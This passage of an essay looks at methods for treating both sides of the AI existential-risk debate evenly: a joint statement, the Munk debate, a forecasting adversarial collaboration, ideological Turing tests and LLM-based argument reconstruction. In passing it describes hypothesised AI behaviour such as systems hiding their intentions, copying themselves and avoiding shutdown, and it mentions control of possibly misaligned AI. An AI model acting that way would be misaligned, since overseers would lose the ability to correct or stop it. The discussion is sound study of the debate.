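Both sides also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. That is close to premise 5. The *AI 2027* side endorses it for weaker systems, but thinks that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and that alignment is therefore essential for strong AGI. Alexander's Mossad analogy makes the same point, but also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay weak.

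Part of the statement is already out of date. Its signers expected that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work independently for long periods, but by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They also expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently, which already looks too cautious for mathematics. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, but allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

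The *AI 2027* team had agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so early discoveries by AI would move them back toward their original forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI does best at tasks where someone can check the answer, as Narayanan also said in Seoul, and that a new theorem doesn't change how offices work. This reply defends their view of the economy better than it defends premise 4, which would be hard to maintain if AI systems working alone regularly found things that experts with AI tools of their own had missed.

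## Methods for giving both sides the same treatment

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much uneven repair could matter. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI will disempower humanity and that it won't, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then hears one argument from each side. An argument doubles the odds in its own favor if she hears it as its author put it, and multiplies them by four if someone has repaired it. After she has heard both,

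odds that the risk is real = multiplier of the risk argument ÷ multiplier of the skeptic's argument

Her belief in the risk, as a probability, is odds ÷ (1 + odds).

| Arguments that someone has repaired | Odds | Belief in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 50% |
| Only the risk argument | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 67% |
| Both | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Both, but the skeptic's improves only to 2.5 | 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 | 62% |

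If someone repairs only the risk argument, her belief rises by 17 points even though she has learned nothing new about AI. In the last row, she gives both arguments the same treatment and still doesn't end up at 50%, because the skeptic's argument had less room for improvement.

She can also correct for an imbalance without repairing any arguments. If she knows that nobody has tried to improve the skeptic's argument, and guesses that its multiplier would be between 2 and 4 if someone did, her belief should be between 50% and 67%.

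The multipliers are invented, and repairing an argument isn't evidence for it. Someone who adds a premise has only pointed out a possibility the reader could have thought of herself, and the premise still needs support. If it has none, the multiplier should go back to 2, or lower if the repair exposed a flaw, as it did with LeCun's formula. The reader also shouldn't apply the multiplier six times because she heard the same argument restated six times.

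### An evening's debate

A public debate gives both sides equal time. In Toronto on June 22, 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by rebuttals, about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the Munk debate, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. The video of the debate gives 61% in favor at the end, but the later tally was 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt didn't know how many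 people had replied. With 500 replies, the margin of error would be about four points, even if the people who replied were typical of the audience.

Munk Debates (2023) reported a few days later that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But three points is the *net* change, which would have been the same if 20% had moved toward the skeptics and 17% had moved the other way.

Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, agreed with Bengio and Tegmark but thought the two teams had talked past each other in five ways:

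1. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people will solve the problem. His opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. In the same way, an outsider may say that fires seldom spread through cities, while the fire chief worries about it constantly.
2. All four speakers argued about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The motion mentioned neither. If a meteor were going to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.
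3. Both teams chose their words partly for the mood they would create.
4. Everyone kept switching from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
5. Mitchell said that talking about the risk distracts from present harms, which assumes that the risk is small instead of showing it.

Equal time doesn't stop speakers from changing the subject, which takes no more time than answering. A moderator could keep asking how each point bears on the motion, but Byrnes thought the moderator of this debate had also drifted off topic.

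Byrnes also guessed what might change Mitchell's mind. He would try to persuade her that nobody can be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years away from some ability, and that 30 years is still the foreseeable future. He would add that a system can know what people consider right without caring about it, and that a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. For the last point, he imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach Earth. Nobody would call the chance that the aliens will wipe us out negligible, even though it couldn't be calculated.

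These are good questions to ask Mitchell, but they rely on guesses about her view. He supplied the figures, since she hadn't said how many years she meant by "foreseeable". She could also answer that the astronomers can *see* the fleet, whereas she thinks nobody has yet seen anything comparable in AI.

Von Wendt, who says he is heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, summarized the four speakers' positions in a table. It originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Von Wendt corrected this because a commenter writing as Bengio happened to read the post and explained that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. The table still lists LeCun as rejecting the orthogonality thesis, although in 2019 he based his own argument on something very close to it.

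The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had used a more promising method before the debate, in interviews that The Hub (2023) published. He asked LeCun for his main argument, what would make him concerned, and which opposing argument he took most seriously. For his main argument, LeCun compared AI to turbojets, which nobody could have made safe in 1930 because they hadn't been invented yet. When asked what would make him concerned, he explained why he disagreed with Hinton but named nothing that would change his mind. When asked about opposing arguments, he said he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety and had a possible solution, though nobody had built it.

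LeCun also told Griffiths that if people can't make AI safe, they won't build it. Tegmark said in his own interview that commercial pressure had already led companies to ignore long-standing advice, such as not connecting powerful systems to the internet. A crux of their disagreement was therefore whether companies would stop if they couldn't make AI safe, and Griffiths could have found it by asking each man to respond to the other's answer.

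### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together, summarize each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Critics, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI.

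*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which was therefore smaller and more intensive. It had 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They debated online and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarize the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

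| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussions caused little of the small shift in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

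In the small model, repairing only one side's argument changed the odds by a factor of two. At the end of this project, the median concerned participant's odds were about 200 times the median skeptic's. Producing that gap would take nearly eight imbalances of that invented size, all favoring the same side. Uneven repair may have contributed, but something else probably accounts for most of the gap.

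Rosenberg and colleagues looked for near-term cruxes, meaning questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates of AI risk. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it must be if her estimates are consistent. In a matching example, a skeptic who starts at 1% moves to either 3.4% or 0.4%. Questions like these are informative by the project's standards, but their answers would still leave the two groups' estimates far apart.

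The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about alignment research, whereas the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If everyone waits for everyone else, a group's views might not change.

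Most of these questions are still open. The break-ins of summer 2026 are close to the kind of demonstration skeptics said would change their minds, but breaking into a company is easier than surviving shutdown attempts.

The two groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as killing half of humanity or making life miserable. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants reasoned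 from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

The project's definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. It excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have no say, although the risk argument predicts this as one of the outcomes. A commenter under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, similarly thought the focus on extinction might be misleading, because they consider extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction.

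### Did the two groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues used a final survey to ask everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They sorted the answers under headings and compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for it. They conclude that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

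The skeptics' account of the concerned group's arguments matched the original more closely than the reverse. It covered five of that group's own six headings, including alignment, instrumental convergence and reckless incentives. The skeptics' arguments also had six headings, but the concerned group's account of them had only four, with none for the skeptics' doubt that AI would want to harm large numbers of people or for their view that 2100 is too soon. The first omission is significant because that doubt is a denial of steps 3 and 4 of the risk argument. However, with only three answers each, participants may have left out arguments they knew, and one did mention that an AI would probably have to *want* to kill everyone.

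The groups had also prepared differently. The organizers asked the skeptics to read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and arranged for them to have three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The organizers reasonably wanted to find out whether skeptics would change their minds once they knew the arguments, but a symmetric version would also have given the concerned group a reading list chosen by skeptics. Nobody directly asked the participants whether the other side had understood them, which is the central question in Dennett's first rule.

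The project is still strong evidence against the hope that a careful hearing will bring the two sides closer to agreement. Its 22 participants spent two months on it, and the median skeptic moved by 0.02 points. Some of the skeptics were quite worried, though. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If that is right, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability.

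Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on ordinary research questions seem to get more out of it. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. Most found the projects harder than their usual work, mainly because the two sides had to agree on methods in advance. But serious conflicts were rare, and many thought the results were better. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but they often came to understand the problem in a more nuanced way. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the findings leave out anyone who gave up in frustration.

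### Writing something together

Asterisk explains that the joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a Washington research center. Kapoor, Carlini and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

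The joint statement was a demanding test of fidelity, because every signer had to accept every description of their own position. It also helped that someone from neither team wrote the first draft. But any signer could veto a claim, so the process is better at finding common ground than at showing who is right. The signers agreed about the next few years, and their shared view of how long AI can work by itself has already proved wrong. The first commenter asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement contains no answer, although the signers said they were working on ways to measure which of their two futures was approaching.

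The workshop and the forecasting project used different people and methods, and neither found much near-term disagreement that could explain the long-term disagreement. Better descriptions of what AI will do next year may therefore not help much. Participants could instead discuss why their expectations for later years differ so much.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to move the discussion to what people need to build. They argue that humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside it, and if relations between rival powers are stable enough to allow this. They hope that polarized camps can work on these conditions together. A Fudan University summary with the same title (2026) describes the camps as people who insist on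 rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat.

Someone can work on both conditions without a view on how likely extinction is, which avoids a lot of argument. But the method doesn't reconstruct anyone's reasons, and the two camps leave out several skeptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor. Bender would probably object to talk of "coexisting" with software, since she thinks such language presents a product as a character. For people like her, the shared goal assumes the premise they reject.

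### Approval before criticism, and a cap on additions

A single writer can borrow the best feature of the joint statement. Before criticizing an argument, the writer sends its author the numbered premises and asks three questions:

1. Is this your argument?
2. Which of these premises were you relying on before you read this?
3. What is missing?

The second question is meant to catch cases where authors accept a reconstruction because it improves their argument. Even one short reply can help a lot, as the correction to von Wendt's table shows.

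Asking authors to review restatements of their arguments takes the critic a week or two, and takes the authors' time as well. Authors may not answer, especially if they are famous or dislike the critic. Some might withhold approval from every restatement that makes their argument look bad. It is sensible to set a deadline, publish any objections beside the restatement, and then criticize it anyway. It also helps to ask authors on both sides. A writer who consults Carlsmith but relies on interviews for LeCun's views gives only one of them a chance to respond.

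A cap on added premises limits how much the writer can repair each argument. Before starting, the writer chooses how many new premises to allow each side, then labels each one added. With a cap of one, the writer can give the panelist who trusts the off switch either "people would notice the danger in time" or "companies will shut down a system even when it's expensive", but not both. Readers can then see that her argument depends on two separate things going well. For the panelist who thinks smarter systems will end up in charge, the writer must likewise choose between "systems will hide their intentions" and "companies will ignore the warnings".

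The cap on additions is arbitrary, and a writer can get around it by packing three claims into one sentence. Counting each claim that could be false on its own as a separate addition makes this harder. A cap can also be unfair to an interview remark, which needs more additions than a paper does. The writer can show each argument with no additions, then with one, then with two, so readers can see how much each addition contributed.

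*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests another way to apply one procedure to both sides. It sorts the arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast by people who fear AI and people who welcome it into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This makes some uneven treatment easier to notice, such as when a critic has supplied one side's causal premises but left the other side with only its definitions. But the paper has only a "doomer" and a "boomer" side, so the sorting will leave out part of the view of anyone who fits neither.

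### Blind tests of understanding

The ideological Turing test, in which a critic tries to pass as a believer, doesn't require the author's cooperation. People have run versions of it for over 50 years.

In a 1972 experiment described by Econlib, supporters and opponents of war ("hawks" and "doves") judged statements of their own side's position, some by their own side and some by the other. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. So doves seemed to exaggerate what hawks believe, and hawks seemed to barely exaggerate what doves believe, but a difference of five statements out of 40 could easily be chance.

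More recent results are encouraging. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned supporters of both American parties to write 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". Each side imitated the other convincingly. Other studies have found that partisans badly misjudge each other, but Experimental History's article on the experiment points out that people sometimes answer surveys to express their feelings about the other side. Someone trying to pass as an opponent has less reason to do that.

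For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people in Britain, 200 from each side of three disputes. They counted an imitation of the other side's argument as a pass if real believers agreed with it at least as often as they agreed with each other's arguments. PsyPost's *Can you think like your political opponent* reports pass rates of 54% for COVID-19 vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism. If passing meant matching the typical genuine argument, only about half of genuine arguments would pass, so even 54% is a good result.

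But this version measures agreement, and people also agree with restatements that improve on their own arguments. An impostor who wrote a better case for veganism than most vegans do would pass easily, and so would an iron man of LeCun's argument. Asking judges to guess who is genuine avoids that problem, but they may judge style instead. In a contest on the blog of Ozy Brennan, the critic of steelmanning, supporters and opponents of social justice activism imitated each other. One supporter, the blogger who wrote *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, came second by convincing 75% of readers with an imitation of an opponent. The same blogger's sincere entry tied for least convincing among those by real supporters, perhaps because it was short and hurried.

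People may caricature an opposing view if they have no incentive to present it convincingly. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) describes an experiment that rewards participants for persuading a judge that they hold the opposite view. Participants argue for their own position or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing. The experiment is designed to reduce hostility between opponents, not to make a critic's summary more accurate.

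A 100-word test is probably too easy for the AI dispute. A critic could learn to write "AI is a tool, and society adapts slowly" without knowing that Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on comparing AI with people who *use* AI. Judges should therefore be able to ask follow-up questions, such as "What would change your mind?" and "Which of your allies do you disagree with?" The test also needs enough believers in each view to serve as judges. This is possible for the risk argument and perhaps for the normal-technology view, but probably not for LeCun's plan to build safe machines, for which the best judge is LeCun himself.

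Passing the test doesn't bring agreement. The forecasters could explain each other's main arguments but remained about 20 points apart. A critic who passes can credibly say "I understand this and think it's wrong", and readers know to look for the error somewhere other than in the critic's summary.

### Swapping the stance in a prompt

A language model can write matching arguments for both sides in seconds. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) includes a prompt in which a model must argue an assigned side of one political proposition, with three arguments from each of five ideological traditions. The model must keep to that side even when it seems unusual for the tradition. The same prompt can produce the opposing arguments with only the assigned side changed, much as Lord and his co-authors reversed the result of an invented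 study and kept the method.

That prompt was written to generate data, but the same idea could help a writer check whether a model repairs one side's arguments more than the other's. The writer gives the model each panelist's remarks in a separate conversation, with identical instructions to turn them into numbered premises, add at most two and label the additions. After repeating this many times, the writer compares how many premises the model added for each side, how well it supported them and how often it hedged. If it regularly adds two premises for one side and none for the other, the writer has found an imbalance to correct. The title of the 2026 paper suggests that what a model knows about its user can affect its responses, so the writer should keep that constant too.

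Asking a model to reconstruct both sides' arguments takes little effort, but the results can mislead in both directions. Models learn from published text, which contains many more careful versions of the risk argument than of the replies. A model may therefore repair the risk argument better even when it follows the same instructions for both sides, and the writer can't tell from the output alone whether that argument is better or has just had more earlier work done on it. If the prompt requires three reasons for each side, the model will supply three whether or not three good ones exist, which can make the sides look more equal than they are. People who know the dispute still have to judge the results, preferably without knowing which side the writer favors.
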